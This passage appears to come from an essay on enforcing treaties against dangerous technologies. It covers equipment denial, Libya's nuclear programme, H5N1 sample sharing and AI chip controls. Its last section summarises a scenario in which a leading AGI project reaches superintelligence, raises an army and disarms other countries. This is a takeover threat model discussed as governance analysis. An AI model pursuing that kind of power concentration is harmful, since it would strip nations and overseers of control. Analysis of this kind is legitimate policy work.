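Members can sometimes stop a programme without making the government surrender, by withholding something the programme needs. During the delay, the government may change its mind, lose an election or find a better use for its money. Suppose a programme would take five years, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that the government abandons it. The programme has a 59 percent chance of being completed (0.9⁵). If members withhold enough equipment to stretch the work to ten years, the chance falls to 35 percent, and at twenty years it is 12 percent.

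Libya came close to this pattern. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, spent years trying to build a nuclear bomb and bought centrifuge parts from a Pakistani smuggling network, but his engineers never completed a working enrichment plant. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for the plant and diverted it to an Italian port, and Gaddafi gave up the programme that December. He also wanted sanctions to end, and the invasion of Iraq that spring may have frightened him, so his decision can't be credited to denial alone.

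Libya became a weaker example in 2011, when a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who was killed that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said Western promises had tricked Libya into disarming. A coalition that uses denial to create time for a bargain has to keep its side of the bargain afterwards, or the next government it bargains with will expect the same fate as Gaddafi's.

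Denial suits some technologies much better than others. For AI, Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled all existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to build what it needed. Their draft lets countries keep supervised chips, so it leaves less warning time. They mention that members could add stronger safeguards. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or countries could put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them after a breach.

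The virus treaty can't rely on withholding equipment as heavily as an AI treaty could. Many countries make the equipment for a virus laboratory, and a small team needs little of it, whereas an AI developer needs many chips. Once scientists have made the virus, withholding more equipment won't remove it. Delaying the work would still give other countries time to prepare vaccines, protective clothing and ventilation, which would reduce the damage from a release.

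### How many governments are determined

Most governments that resist a rule would accept it in exchange for something. *What if states don't listen?* gives the example of Indonesia, which had 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu between July 2005 and December 2007, 81 percent of them fatal. The government refused to share virus samples with foreign laboratories, which could have left the region unprepared for an epidemic. Indonesia objected that companies used samples from poor countries to develop vaccines that those countries could not afford. In 2011 members of the World Health Organization agreed on a system for sharing flu samples and the benefits from them, including vaccines.

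Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances, export controls and the non-proliferation treaty helped, and many governments concluded that a bomb would not make them safer. Iklé's pessimism about adventurous violators may be correct, but it applies to only a few states.

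A treaty that stops most dangerous programmes can still leave enough of them to cause a disaster. Suppose that without a treaty, 20 governments would run virus programmes, each with a 1 percent chance per year of starting a pandemic. The chance of at least one pandemic in a year would be about 18 percent. If the treaty stops 18 of the programmes, that chance falls to about 2 percent, but over thirty years the two remaining programmes would still have a 45 percent chance of causing a pandemic.

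The critics are therefore right that penalties can't make the world safe from a determined violator. But the treaty would let intelligence agencies and diplomats concentrate on two governments instead of 20. Those two would also have fewer suppliers and fewer other governments doing the same thing, which could make them easier to negotiate with.

### If an AI project could disarm everyone else

These replies assume that nobody can safely overpower a nuclear state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how that could change. The first organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, might use it to develop still better AI. If progress became fast enough, the organisation could reach superintelligence long before its rivals. It might then automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly,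 disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from catching up. That would make it a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one.

Forethought presents this as a possibility in a work-in-progress note. It depends on very fast progress that lasts a long time and stays within a single project. Rivals might catch up, or shortages of chips and factories might slow progress. The project would also have to find and disable hidden missiles and submarines before anyone used them, since a single mistake could lead to nuclear war.

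Forethought thinks a private company running the project would be least likely to gain this kind of power, because its own government could watch it and take control. Other countries might restrain a government's project by threatening war or refusing to supply parts for making chips. A group of countries would be harder to restrain, because it would have stronger armies and could contain the whole chip supply chain.

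If Forethought is right, a coalition that began without an army could end up with more physical power than any army in history. Dufek similarly concludes that whoever controls asteroid defence and can declare an emergency would effectively become sovereign over everything else. Fear of tyranny was one reason to leave out the army, and such a coalition would give even more reason for that fear.

Forethought therefore suggests rules that members should agree on before anyone builds AGI. It weakly prefers a project run by several democracies, because each could resist if another became authoritarian. Members would fix their weighted votes in advance, so that a country couldn't gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the first agreement on the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and members would then negotiate a permanent one. The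 project would share its benefits with countries outside it and make credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

These promises are the weakest part of the plan. Other countries can threaten to withhold supplies or go to war before the project succeeds, but afterwards no outsider could make it keep its word. Hobbes described the same problem in agreements where one side must perform first and has no assurance that the other will follow. Rivals that foresee this may act early. Forethought warns that they might steal the AI system, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project.
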